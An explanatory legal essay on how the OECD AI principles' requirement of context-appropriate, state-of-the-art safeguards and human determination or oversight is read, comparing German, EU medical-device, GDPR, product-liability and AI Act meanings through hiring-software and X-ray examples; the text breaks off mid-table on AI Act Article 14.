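# Safeguards proportionate to context for AI systems: how "state of the art" and human determination requirements are interpreted

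## The clause in international AI principles and what its words leave open

Governments have adopted international principles on how people should build and use artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Under many of these principles, whoever builds or runs a system should put safeguards around it, including human control, that fit the situation and current technical knowledge. The best-known version comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy states, which adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in May 2019. The OECD did not define the key terms, so legislators, courts, regulators and companies have since had to work out what those terms require in practice.

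A retailer that receives 2,000 applications for 20 jobs might buy software that scores each CV and shows recruiters the 100 with the highest scores. At three minutes each, reading those 100 would take five hours, while reading all 2,000 would take 100 hours. The retailer could arrange human control in several ways. Recruiters could read every application and treat the score as one factor among several, or they could read only the top 100. The retailer could let rejected applicants ask for a person to review their application. Or a manager could check each month whether the tool rejects women or older applicants more often than others, with the power to switch it off. Each arrangement gives people some control, but they differ greatly in cost and in what they do for the applicant the software ranks 1,400th. Which of them would the OECD's clause require?

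### The wording of 2019 and of 2024

The clause is in principle 1.2 of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Under part (a), "AI actors" should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, which for the OECD include dignity, autonomy, privacy and non-discrimination. Under part (b), they should do this by putting safeguards in place, "such as capacity for human determination". These safeguards should be "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of art". Human determination here is a person's ability to decide an outcome instead of leaving it to the system.

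The text took about a year to produce. An OECD committee agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group. The group had more than 50 members from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and the technical community, and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, in Paris, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Dubai. The committee approved a draft in March 2019, and ministers adopted it on 22 May. The group's paper, which the OECD published separately, sets out a common understanding of what an AI system is and of the stages in its life.

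Ministers revised the Recommendation on 3 May 2024. The current text replaces human determination with "capacity for human agency and oversight" as the example of a safeguard, and adds that safeguards should address risks from "uses outside of intended purpose, intentional misuse, or unintentional misuse". Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, compared the two versions and judged the amendments to principle 1.2 substantial and those to the other principles minor.

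The OECD (2024) gave its reasons for the addition in an April 2024 report to ministers. It argued that AI systems adapt and learn, so people can repurpose them for tasks their designers never intended. Malicious users can use them for cyberattacks or disinformation, and others can misuse them unintentionally through human error, technical failure or unforeseen circumstances. For example, the retailer might pick managers with a hiring tool built for warehouse jobs, or a recruiter might read a score of 70 as a 70% chance that the applicant will do well.

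The same report's discussion of the principle gives no reason for the change from "determination" to "agency and oversight". The new phrase was already in use in Europe, where an EU expert group had made it the heading of the first requirement in its 2019 ethics guidelines. The research handbook chapter *Human Agency and Oversight* explains the phrase as requiring a system to support the user's own agency and to allow people to oversee it. That is broader than determination but looser about who decides. A manager who reviews the hiring tool's statistics once a month is overseeing it, even though nobody has determined the outcome for any single applicant.

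The OECD may not have intended much by the swap. Its published rationale for the 2019 principle already referred to a capacity for "human intervention and oversight" and treated the two ideas as closely related. The choice between "including" and "such as" matters more. The 2024 report suggested that the principle could call for "robust mechanisms and safeguards, including the capacity for human agency and oversight", which would have made human control a part of whatever safeguards an AI actor chose. The version ministers adopted omits "robust" and keeps the old "such as". The report's sentence may have been loose paraphrase rather than a drafting proposal, so the difference is weak evidence of what anyone intended.

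A different principle has a firmer statement about control. The new 1.4(b) calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", so that systems that risk undue harm or behave in undesired ways can be overridden, repaired or decommissioned. The OECD connected this addition to the debate about humans losing control of AI, a main topic at the United Kingdom's November 2023 summit. In its summary of the revision, the OECD describes systems being overridden "by human interaction", but 1.4(b) does not include those words, so an automatic cut-off might satisfy it.

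### Who must act, and whether human control is a duty

The clause is addressed to AI actors, meaning everyone who plays an active part in the life of a system, "including organisations and individuals that deploy or operate AI". The firm that wrote the hiring software is plainly an AI actor. The retailer is a less certain case because "deploy" has more than one meaning. The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it under its own authority, so the software firm is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. The OECD's guidance for companies groups deployment with design and development, and puts businesses that merely use AI in their operations in a separate group. The retailer could therefore be a deployer under the AI Act but a "user" under the OECD guidance. The OECD would still expect the retailer, as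 a user, to check the AI systems it relies on.

AI actors should apply the principles "according to their respective roles", and neither company can provide human control alone. The software firm can build a screen that lets recruiters open any of the 2,000 files and see why each got its score, but only the retailer can give them the time to do so.

"Such as" introduces an example, so on an ordinary reading, an AI actor could follow the clause without any human control if it chose other safeguards and could show that they protected people's rights in the circumstances. The OECD's rationale for the principle supports this reading, since it lists human determination beside human rights impact assessments, codes of ethical conduct, and quality labels and certificates. Government practice supports it too. When the OECD reviewed five years of implementation, its examples under principle 1.2 were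 impact assessments (compulsory for Dutch public authorities that use algorithms), privacy measures, a Turkish trust stamp and projects against bias, and it presented none of them as a measure of human control.

Human control is the only example the drafters gave in both versions, which suggests that they considered it the normal case. That emphasis does not make it an obligation, but an employer that left it out would at least owe an explanation.

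### What a "capacity" is

A capacity is something that a person has, whether or not they use it. If the retailer's recruiters are free to open the file of applicant 1,400 and never do, the capacity exists on paper. Engineers and lawyers usually sort the possible arrangements by where the person stands in relation to the "loop" in which a system takes in information and acts on it:

- With a human in the loop, no outcome takes effect until a person has acted on it.
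- With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in.
- With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody is in a position to intervene in the individual case.

The OECD explains human determination as a "human in the loop", the most demanding of these. This label is hard to apply to a whole system, as the hiring tool shows. A person is in the loop for the 100 applicants on the recruiters' screen, but not for the other 1,900, who are rejected without anyone looking at their applications. The retailer could truthfully say that people make all its hiring decisions, even though nobody read 95% of the applications.

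Even for the top 100 candidates, having a recruiter review the CVs does not guarantee that the recruiter exercises judgement. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A recruiter who sees "91/100" above a CV may read it as a strong candidate's. Neither version of the clause distinguishes a reviewer who can and sometimes does change the result from one who confirms whatever the screen shows.

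### "Appropriate to the context"

These words express proportionality, the requirement that the burden of a safeguard fit the risk it addresses. They can reduce the demand for human control to almost nothing, as for a tool that sorts holiday photographs, or raise it considerably, as for one that helps set prison sentences.

On 19 February 2026, the OECD published guidance to help companies apply the AI principles together with its older guidelines for multinational enterprises, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Under the guidance, companies are to rank harms by likelihood and severity. Severity depends on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it reaches) and irremediability (how far anyone can restore the earlier situation). The OECD also lists CV-sorting software among the uses that leading frameworks treat as potentially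 high-risk.

The retailer's tool looks fairly serious on those factors. Losing a chance at a job is less grave than a prison sentence, but it can matter a great deal to the applicant. The tool turns away 1,900 people in a single round, and if competitors buy the same software, they may reject the same applicants for the same reason. Once the 20 jobs are filled, an apology can't restore a rejected applicant's chance at one. Likelihood is the hardest factor to judge, because the retailer probably doesn't know how often the ranking is wrong.

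But in the same guidance, the OECD also wants efforts to be proportionate to the company's size and resources, and describes due diligence as "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement". A shop with six employees could therefore defend lighter checks than a national chain using identical software, although a wrongly rejected applicant loses as much in either case. Concern for small firms is reasonable, but it means that "context" covers the circumstances of the company as well as those of the people it affects, and the clause contains no rule for when the two conflict.

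The guidance on human control advises developers to review how people will use and oversee a system's output, and to be open about human review of significant decisions and about appeals, but it does not specify how much oversight or review is needed. *Risk-agnostic approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, from the unions' advisory committee at the OECD (TUAC), complains that trade unions had expected concrete actions with clear examples, and that the OECD had instead declined to single out particular risks. The OECD defends that choice as a way to keep the guidance from going out of date.

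### "Consistent with the state of the art"

If good methods exist for letting recruiters review a ranking without simply following it, and competent firms use them, then "state of the art" sets a minimum. A retailer that ignores those methods falls below it, and the minimum rises as methods improve, without anyone amending the text. Lawyers call such a term a dynamic reference.

Now suppose no such method exists. One reading is that the retailer has done all it can and may keep using the tool, since nobody can be consistent with knowledge that does not exist. The other is that a company that cannot protect applicants' rights with any known safeguard should not let the tool reject people. The first reading turns the phrase into a convenient excuse, because companies would then have the lightest duties for the systems that are least understood.

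The text leaves both the stricter and the permissive reading open. The structure of principle 1.2 favours the stricter one, because "state of the art" qualifies only part (b), on means. Part (a), on respecting rights, has no such limit, so a lack of good tools would not excuse a violation. The drafters also used more explicit wording when they wanted to allow for technical limits. In the 2024 text, mechanisms to protect the integrity of information should be in place "where technically feasible". But principle 1.5 supports the permissive reading. It makes AI actors accountable for respecting all the other principles according to their role, the context and the state of the art, so the qualifier applies again when someone must answer for a failure.

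The 2024 revision introduced a small grammatical ambiguity. In 2019, the safeguards themselves had to be appropriate and consistent with the state of the art. The qualifying words now follow the passage on misuse and begin "in a manner", so they could apply to the whole duty to implement safeguards or only to the part about addressing misuse. The broader reading is more natural, and the OECD gave no sign of intending the narrower one.

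The definitions section covers AI system, lifecycle, AI actors, AI knowledge and stakeholders, but not state of the art. Elsewhere, the OECD tends to use the term for work near the research frontier. In the 2026 guidance, it advises developers to apply "state-of-the-art alignment and safety techniques such as inverse reinforcement learning", in which a system infers what people want from their behaviour. Few people buying hiring software would expect that. The retailer is almost certainly behind the state of the art if the phrase means the research frontier, but may comply by copying its competitors if it means what competent firms ordinarily do.

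Under either meaning, safeguards leave some residual risk. For example, recruiters will overlook good candidates even with excellent tools. The OECD sets a rough limit for safety and security in principle 1.4, under which systems should not pose "unreasonable" risks, but principle 1.2 has no equivalent for the risk to an applicant's rights.

### The G20, UNESCO and the Council of Europe

Within weeks, the G20 adopted the OECD's clause on human determination in its own AI principles, which were drawn from the OECD text and welcomed by leaders at the Osaka summit in June 2019. This extended the clause's political reach to more states, including China and India, without changing its meaning. The G20 has not updated its principles to reflect the OECD's later revision, so both wordings remain in circulation.

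UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, adopted by its member states in November 2021, covers the subject at more length and makes human oversight and determination a separate principle. Under it, states should ensure that responsibility for an AI system can always be traced to a person or a legal entity. People may cede control to a system in limited contexts, but the choice to do so must remain theirs, and as a rule they should not cede life and death decisions. Under a related passage on proportionality, a human should make the final determination where a decision has effects that are irreversible or hard to reverse. This is the closest any of these texts comes to a fixed requirement. It would clearly cover a system that allocates intensive-care beds. Whether it covers the retailer depends on whether losing a job to someone else counts as hard to reverse, which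 a lawyer could argue either way.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention requires states to take measures graduated by the severity and probability of harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. They must also provide for oversight suited to the context and the risk, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. In principle, that last duty covers cases where no safeguard is good enough. States may apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or choose other measures to the same end, so a retailer's obligations would vary from country to country.

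Grading measures by risk requires a method. Before the treaty existed, *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2022) proposed one to the Council of Europe's committee on AI. The method now associated with the convention, HUDERIA, includes a context-based risk analysis, an impact assessment and a mitigation plan, according to the OECD. These steps help an assessor decide how serious a case is, but the assessor must still judge how much human review that level of seriousness requires.

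Only the convention can legally bind states, and only those that ratify it. It needed five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, to take effect. The G20 principles and the UNESCO and OECD recommendations are not binding, though the OECD describes its recommendations as a political commitment that carries "an expectation that Adherents will do their best to implement them". *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD commentary on the 2024 update, presents the looseness as an advantage because 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, can fit the principles to their own conditions. It adds that how they do so will shape what trustworthy AI means in practice. The EU has gone furthest, with a binding article on human oversight in its AI Act and a code of practice for the most advanced models.

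Four international texts bear on the retailer's software, but none contains an instruction it could give to a recruiter. To get one, the retailer would need to know who decides what the state of the art is, since the software firm, a standards body, a regulator and a judge may each give a different answer. It would also need to know whether sufficient human control requires someone to read application 1,400 or only to be able to read it.

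## What "state of the art" already meant in technology law

Lawyers had argued over "state of the art" for decades before the OECD put the phrase in its AI principles. EU laws on machinery, radio equipment, medical devices, cybersecurity and personal data all contain it, but *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'* (Schmitz, 2022) found no standard legal definition in any of them. Courts and regulators have interpreted the phrase one field at a time, and their interpretations range from what most competent firms already do to the most advanced published knowledge.

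The difference matters most for a safeguard that people in a field know about but few of them use. For example, a company sells software that marks X-rays "fracture" or "no fracture", and a doctor confirms or corrects each mark. Researchers have published a test of whether doctors catch the software's mistakes. The tester gives doctors 200 images, 20 of them deliberately marked wrong, and counts how many of those 20 they correct. Two laboratories sell the test for €30,000, but only 3 of the 40 companies in the market have bought it, and no technical standard mentions it. This company knows of the test and skips it. A year later, a doctor accepts a wrong "no fracture" and sends home a patient with a broken hip. The test would have revealed the problem, because doctors using this company's screen layout correct only 8 of 20 planted errors. Did the company fall short of the state of the art?

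### Three levels in the Kalkar decision

The usual starting point is a German dispute over a nuclear reactor. In December 1972, the authorities issued a first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed them to license a reactor only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". A regional court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology, and it referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Constitutional Court upheld the clause and sorted the wordings a legislature could use into three levels.

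The generally accepted rules of technology are the least demanding. An agency or court only has to find out what most practising technicians think. Schmitz explains that a technique must have been proven in practice but need not be the best available. German lawyers presume that technical standards, such as those of the national standards body DIN, express these rules, though anyone can rebut the presumption. The judges considered it a drawback that such rules lag behind developing technology. The X-ray company easily complies with these rules because 37 of the 40 companies in its market do not use the test.

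English translations usually render *Stand der Technik* (the state of technology) as "state of the art". A technique can meet this standard without being generally recognized or confirmed in practice. Schmitz puts the threshold at roughly the point when a technique is mature enough to sell. The X-ray company falls short of this standard because two laboratories sell a working test.

The facts are harder to establish at this level, however, because a judge can't rely only on how many practitioners accept a method and may have to settle a dispute between engineers about whether an unfamiliar one works well. German authorities therefore still tend to look for some track record. The country's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, points to existing standards and to models that others have tested successfully in practice, and adds that nobody can describe the state of the art conclusively for all cases.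 The German emissions statute also gives special weight to processes with a record of successful operation. The X-ray company could argue from this that three users are too few.

The Atomic Energy Act contains the most demanding wording, "the state of science and technology". The operator has to take the precautions that the latest scientific knowledge calls for, whether or not they are technically feasible and available. *Constitution and Laws*, from the German environment ministry (BMUV), explains that the authorities may license a plant only if they can practically rule out hazards to life, health and property. If scientists consider a precaution necessary and nobody can yet build it, the plant gets no licence. The X-ray company would fail this standard if researchers thought the test necessary, even if no laboratory sold it.

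The judges described what agencies and courts must find out at each level, but not which side loses when the facts stay unclear. For reactors, the licensing rule suggests that unresolved doubt should count against the operator, because the authority may grant a licence only if the operator has taken the precautions.

The farm owner's side reasonably complained that parliament had used vague words and so left a decision about plutonium to officials. The Federal Constitutional Court replied that open wording protects people better. It called the clause a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights" because officials can raise their demands as knowledge improves, whereas a rigid rule would keep safety at the level of the year parliament wrote it. The judges also accepted some residual risk, but an accident must be as unlikely as possible, and the graver the possible harm, the less likely it must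 be.

Most German legal writers at the time held that profitability must never influence the necessary level of safety, but Marburger (1981), in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, rejected this as an absolute rule. He argued that a country has limited resources, and that safety demands that shut down something essential, such as the energy supply, can endanger the people they should protect. He agreed that cost is irrelevant where there is clear danger. But danger and acceptable risk differ only in degree, so the cases that reach a court are often those that nobody can clearly classify as one or the other.

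A legal opinion for the Swiss environment office, BAFU's *Rechtsgutachten Stand der Technik*, sorted the many technology clauses in EU and Swiss law into the same three levels, according to how widespread the required technique is. The levels are harder to separate in practice. In *Weg von den allgemein anerkannten Regeln der Technik hin zu ingenieurmäßigen Lösungen*, Halstenberg (2025) argues that German building law should give up the generally accepted rules, a concept from 1871. He says that builders already work largely to the state of technology and that courts often treat any current rulebook as an accepted rule. If he is right, judges are merging the two lower levels in the field where the lowest one began.

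### Medical devices: accepted good practice

In medical device law, "state of the art" is much closer to the generally accepted rules than to *Stand der Technik*. The EU's device regulations require manufacturers to take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art", wording that also appears in Article 8 of the AI Act. ISO 14971:2019, the international standard on medical device risk management, defines the state of the art as a "developed stage of technical capability at a given time", based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. According to a note to the definition, it embodies "what is currently and generally accepted as good practice in technology and medicine" and "does not necessarily imply the most technologically advanced solution".

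The reference to consolidated findings may make this slightly stricter than a test of what most practitioners do. If good studies had shown that a common practice was unsafe, a manufacturer would struggle to defend it on the grounds that everyone else still followed it.

Manufacturers learn what counts as accepted good practice mostly from technical standards. *Guidance on standardisation for medical devices* (MDCG 2021-5, revised 2024) is the fullest official account of how standards relate to the state of the art. It is non-binding and comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which all EU member states are represented. People in the sector commonly take the newest edition of a standard to reflect the state of the art, whether or not the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. But only a cited standard creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities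 treat a product that meets the standard as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers.

These two rules can point to different editions of a standard. In *Global Garden Products*, a 2017 machinery case, the EU's General Court held that a manufacturer could rely on a cited standard until the Commission expressly repealed the citation, even after a newer standard had replaced it. A company can therefore benefit from the legal presumption while using an edition that no longer reflects the state of the art, and a company that follows the newest edition may still have to supply extra evidence.

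Standards are also rebuttable evidence. The MDCG distinguishes "taking into account" the state of the art from complying with it, and no authority can force a manufacturer to use a particular standard, with narrow exceptions such as symbols on labels. A notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before they go on sale, must consider the relevant standards and best practice documents even if the manufacturer doesn't claim to follow them, but it can't make them compulsory. A manufacturer that chooses its own solution must show in its technical documentation that the solution is adequate, for example through a more detailed risk assessment. The General Court took a similar view in its 2023 *Orona* judgment, reasoning that accepting only the measures in a standard would exclude equally safe alternatives and hold back innovation.

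Under this meaning, the X-ray company probably meets the requirement, because three users in 40 do not amount to general acceptance of the test and no standard contains it. If the next edition of a relevant standard included the test, the company would have to run it or explain what it did instead.

One weakness of letting standards settle the matter is that the firms that must meet a standard often help write it. The 37 companies that skip the X-ray test, for example, have little reason to write it into a standard. Schmitz raises this problem in cybersecurity, where German industry associations can propose security standards for their own sectors and the national authority approves them. The associations want approval for what they already regard as best practice, which may fall short of the state of the art.

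Device manufacturers must take the state of the art into account, which leaves them room to depart from it if they can justify doing so. Under the OECD's clause, safeguards should be "consistent with" the state of the art, which on its face leaves less room.

### Data protection: one factor among several

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations must weigh the state of the art against other considerations. Article 32 applies to controllers, which decide why and how to process personal data, and to processors, which handle data for them. Both must provide security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the costs of implementation, the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and how likely and severe any harm to people's rights would be. Article 25 has nearly the same list for controllers designing data protection into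 a system.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the GDPR, explained the list in its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). Controllers must keep up with "current progress in technology that is available in the market". In a footnote, the board builds on *Kalkar* and places the state of the art at *Kalkar*'s middle level, as the technology that exists on the market and is most effective in achieving the objective. A controller can fall below that level without changing anything, if a measure that once gave adequate protection no longer does. The board also applies the phrase to organisational measures such as staff training and internal policies, since a lack of these can undermine good technology. This extension is important for human review of AI outputs, because even a recruiter with an excellent screen needs training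 in how to question a score.

The EDPB says a controller need not spend a disproportionate amount when a cheaper measure is also effective. But it does not accept cost as a reason to leave people unprotected, so the processing must comply with the data protection principles however expensive that is.

Schmitz describes the state of the art as a purely objective benchmark, the same for a rich company and a poor one, with high costs considered afterwards as a justification for doing less. EU law on industrial emissions instead considers cost when setting the benchmark, which it calls "best available techniques". A technique counts as available only if the industry can use it under economically and technically viable conditions. A filter that the industry can't afford is therefore never part of the benchmark for a factory, whereas an expensive security measure can be part of the benchmark under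 the GDPR, and a controller that doesn't use it has to explain why.

In case C-340/21, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) examined how this works after a security failure. *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), a case note, calls it the court's first judgment specifically on those requirements. In July 2019, the media revealed that hackers had broken into the computers of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and that personal data had appeared online. The attack affected more than six million people. One of them sued for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared someone might misuse her data or even blackmail or kidnap her. A Sofia court dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the CJEU whether the breach alone was enough to prove inadequate security and, if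 not, who had to prove what.

The judges decided in the CJEU's *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) that a breach alone does not show that security was inadequate. The GDPR sets up a system for managing risk, they reasoned, and does not claim to eliminate it. A duty to demonstrate appropriate measures would also make no sense if controllers had to prevent every breach. National courts should proceed in two stages:

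1. Identify the risks of a breach and its possible consequences for people, including how likely and how severe they are.
2. Check whether the controller's measures suited those risks, given the state of the art, the cost and the context.

So far this favours the agency, but the claimant won on the burden of proof. The controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate, because a right to compensation would be worth little if the people whose data leaked had to prove what went wrong inside somebody else's computer system. A court must examine the measures, how the controller applied them and their practical effect. An expert's report may help, but judges can't require one in every case or let it decide the case for them. To escape liability for an attack by outsiders, the controller must prove that it was in no way responsible for the damage.

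By this reasoning, the broken hip does not by itself show that the X-ray software's safeguards were inadequate. The GDPR would bind the hospital, as controller, more directly than the software company. But if a court judged the company by the same factors, the company would probably lose, because the test was on sale and effective, and €30,000 is a modest sum for a product that many hospitals use to decide who needs treatment. The company could still win by proving that another measure worked as well, such as having a second doctor read every image marked "no fracture".

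### Product liability: what anyone could have known

Product liability law uses similar words for a different purpose. In the EU, a manufacturer normally has to pay when its defective product injures someone, even if it was not careless. Under the 1985 Product Liability Directive, it could avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time it put the product into circulation did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

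In 1997, the Court of Justice ruled in case C-300/95 on how much knowledge counts under the defence. The Commission had sued the United Kingdom over its version, which asked whether a producer of similar products might have been expected to discover the defect. The Commission feared that this would excuse a company for following the habits of its industry. The Commission lost because British courts could still interpret the statute in line with the directive. But the Court read the directive itself strictly, holding that the benchmark is objective and includes the most advanced knowledge, regardless of what the manufacturer knew or what precautions were usual in its sector.

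The one limit is that the knowledge must have been accessible at the time. The court's Advocate General, who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide, contrasted an American researcher who publishes in an international English-language journal with a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a local one. A European manufacturer could not reasonably be blamed for missing the local article. Because of search engines and machine translation, a manufacturer today would find it harder to call any published result inaccessible.

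The new Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, which includes AI systems. It keeps the defence and its objective standard of knowledge, although member states can exclude the defence under certain conditions. The relevant time now also includes the period when the product remains under the manufacturer's control. A software company that keeps issuing updates may stay in control for years, so it may have to follow research that appears long after the sale.

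The X-ray company cannot use the defence, because the defect was discoverable. Researchers had published a test that would have exposed it, and it makes no difference that almost nobody ran the test or that it cost €30,000. Even without the defence, the company is liable only if the patient establishes that the software was defective and caused the injury. The directive mainly covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so an applicant whom a retailer's hiring software wrongly rejects would normally have no claim under it.

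### The meanings on one scale

One way to compare these meanings is by how widely known the X-ray test must be before skipping it counts against the company. The table lists them from least to most demanding.

| Meaning | Skipping the test counts against the company once... | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | most practitioners accept it | In Germany, whoever disputes a technical standard must rebut it |
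| State of the art for medical devices | it is accepted good practice, usually because a current standard includes it | The manufacturer must show that its own solution is adequate |
| State of the art under the GDPR | somebody sells it at a cost that is reasonable for the risk | The controller must show that its measures were appropriate |
| State of technology in *Kalkar* | somebody sells it, even if few people use it | The agency or court must establish the facts; the decision leaves the burden open |
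| State of science and technology in *Kalkar* | scientists consider it necessary, even if nobody can yet carry it out | The authority must be satisfied before it grants a licence |
| Product liability defence | accessible research would have allowed someone to discover the defect | The manufacturer must show that nobody could have discovered it |

The GDPR ranks below the state of technology only because cost can excuse a controller, and for a grave risk the two standards are nearly the same. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced AI models defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, so it belongs towards the bottom of the table. The order of the last two rows is debatable, since one concerns the precautions a company must take and the other what people could have found out.

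Those two rows also lead to different results when a hazard is well known but has no remedy, a case the OECD's clause leaves open. Suppose researchers have shown that doctors overlook the software's mistakes, but no test or screen design helps. Under the generally accepted rules, the medical device meaning or the state of technology, the company has not ignored any available remedy, so the phrase "state of the art" gives no reason to object. At the highest *Kalkar* level, an authority would refuse permission until someone found a solution. Marburger derived a similar principle from the German constitution, under which the state may not allow new technologies while their risks cannot be sufficiently controlled. Under product liability law, the company could sell the software but could not plead ignorance of the defect if an injured patient sued.

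## High-risk systems in the EU AI Act and its technical standards

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires safeguards like those in the OECD's clause for high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it belongs to a regulated product category, as the X-ray software does, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. A tool that does only narrow or preparatory work can be exempt, but not if it profiles people, and scoring applicants is a form of profiling. The retailer's CV-ranking tool is therefore high-risk. From 2 December 2027, the software firm will have duties as its provider and the retailer as its deployer. Standards bodies are still writing most of the technical standards that should explain these duties.

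### Taking the state of the art into account

Under Article 8(1), a high-risk system must meet the requirements in the articles that follow, taking into account its intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art" on AI. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A firm that sells a tool for ranking warehouse applicants has to examine how well it does this. It must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a retailer using the tool to choose managers. Recital 64, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the provider's measures should be proportionate and effective, so a low-cost measure such as a warning in the manual isn't enough if nobody reads it.

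The Act does not define "generally acknowledged state of the art". In medical device law the phrase means currently accepted good practice, and the AI Act's drafters probably meant something similar, since the Act is modelled on EU product law. But the non-binding summary on the European Commission's *Article 8* page describes it as "the latest developments in AI technology", which is closer to the research frontier. The Act's wording should prevail over the summary, so a software firm probably does not have to adopt a method from last month's conference paper until it is more widely accepted.

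Accepted practice gives the software firm less guidance than it gives a device manufacturer, which can consult decades of standards. No finished European standard describes how recruiters should review a ranking of 2,000 people.

### How much residual risk is acceptable

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. The provider identifies and estimates the risks, then takes measures in a set order. It removes or reduces risks through design as far as technically feasible, adds controls for those it can't eliminate, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. These measures must ensure that the residual risk, both from each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable".

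The article does not specify who judges or by what measure. In practice, providers of hiring software judge first because they assess their own products without an outside body, though a public authority may later disagree.

One proposal is to borrow a test from British safety law, which requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Some risks are intolerable whatever the benefit, and others are too small to need action. For risks in between, the operator must keep adding safeguards until the burden of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The AI Act is similarly tiered, with banned practices at the top, lightly regulated uses at the bottom and high-risk systems in between.

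Suppose that 10 of the 1,900 applicants whose files the retailer never opens would have impressed a recruiter. Reading all 1,900 files would take 95 hours and, at €30 an hour, cost €2,850, or €285 for each good candidate found. The retailer would struggle to call €285 grossly disproportionate when someone's livelihood may depend on it. If there were only one such candidate, finding that person would cost €2,850, and it would be less clear whether the cost was grossly disproportionate. A random check of 100 files would cost €150 and would probably miss most of the 10, but repeating it over several hiring rounds would show roughly how often the ranking misses good candidates. To apply ALARP, somebody has to put a value on a fair chance at a job, and the Act doesn't provide one.

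The wording of Article 9 is an obstacle to this reading because its first step refers to technical feasibility and not to cost. The same argument has already arisen in European medical device law, where annexes to the 2012 European edition of ISO 14971 warned manufacturers that a duty to reduce risk "as far as possible" left no room for economic considerations. Supporters of ALARP can reply that recital 64 calls for proportionate measures and that Article 9(4) refers to an "appropriate balance".

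ALARP is harder to apply to rights than to physical safety. It developed around mines and factories, where the harm is injury and engineers can estimate how often it happens. If the hiring tool systematically ranks women lower, the result may be unlawful discrimination, and an employer generally can't defend that by showing that the repair was expensive. Supporters can sensibly treat unlawful bias as intolerable and apply the cost test only to what remains. But the test then can't help determine where unlawful bias begins, which may be the question applicants care about most.

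Article 9(3) limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Read literally, this excludes a serious risk that nobody knows how to reduce. The OECD's clause leaves open what a company must do when no good safeguard exists, and the literal reading would give the permissive answer. On a stricter reading, the overall residual risk includes all remaining risks, so a provider that cannot bring it to an acceptable level must not sell the system. I expect courts to prefer the stricter reading where the harm is grave, but they can't settle the point until the duties apply.

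The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to ban the sale of systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to a recital, safeguards are adequate if they match state-of-the-art measures and also demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A provider with the best filter on the market would therefore still break the rule if the filter didn't work. Article 9 doesn't state this as explicitly for hiring tools.

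### Human oversight in Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the article's current text. The first of its five paragraphs requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, including through suitable interface tools. A hiring tool that gave recruiters only a list of 100 names would probably fail this requirement, because they could not see whom it had left out.

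Under the second paragraph, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight therefore supplements those requirements, and a provider can't offer it as a substitute for testing the tool for bias.

Article 14(3) requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The OECD's clause does not include autonomy, which varies within the hiring tool. The tool only advises a recruiter on the top 100 applicants, but its ranking in effect decides the outcome for the other 1,900. This is a reason to put more oversight at the bottom of the list than most employers would. The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do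 both.

The fourth paragraph lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies them to the hiring tool, using illustrative measures that the Act does not prescribe.

| Overseers must be able to... | The software firm could build... | The retailer could arrange... |
|---|---|---|
| understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | reports of error rates for each type of job, and alerts when scores shift | a named person who reads the reports and can question the firm |
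| remain aware of automation bias | a screen that asks for the recruiter's opinion before showing the score | training exercises with deliberately wrong scores |
| interpret the output correctly | the main reasons for each score, and a note that 70 does not mean a 70% chance of success | time to compare those reasons with the CV |
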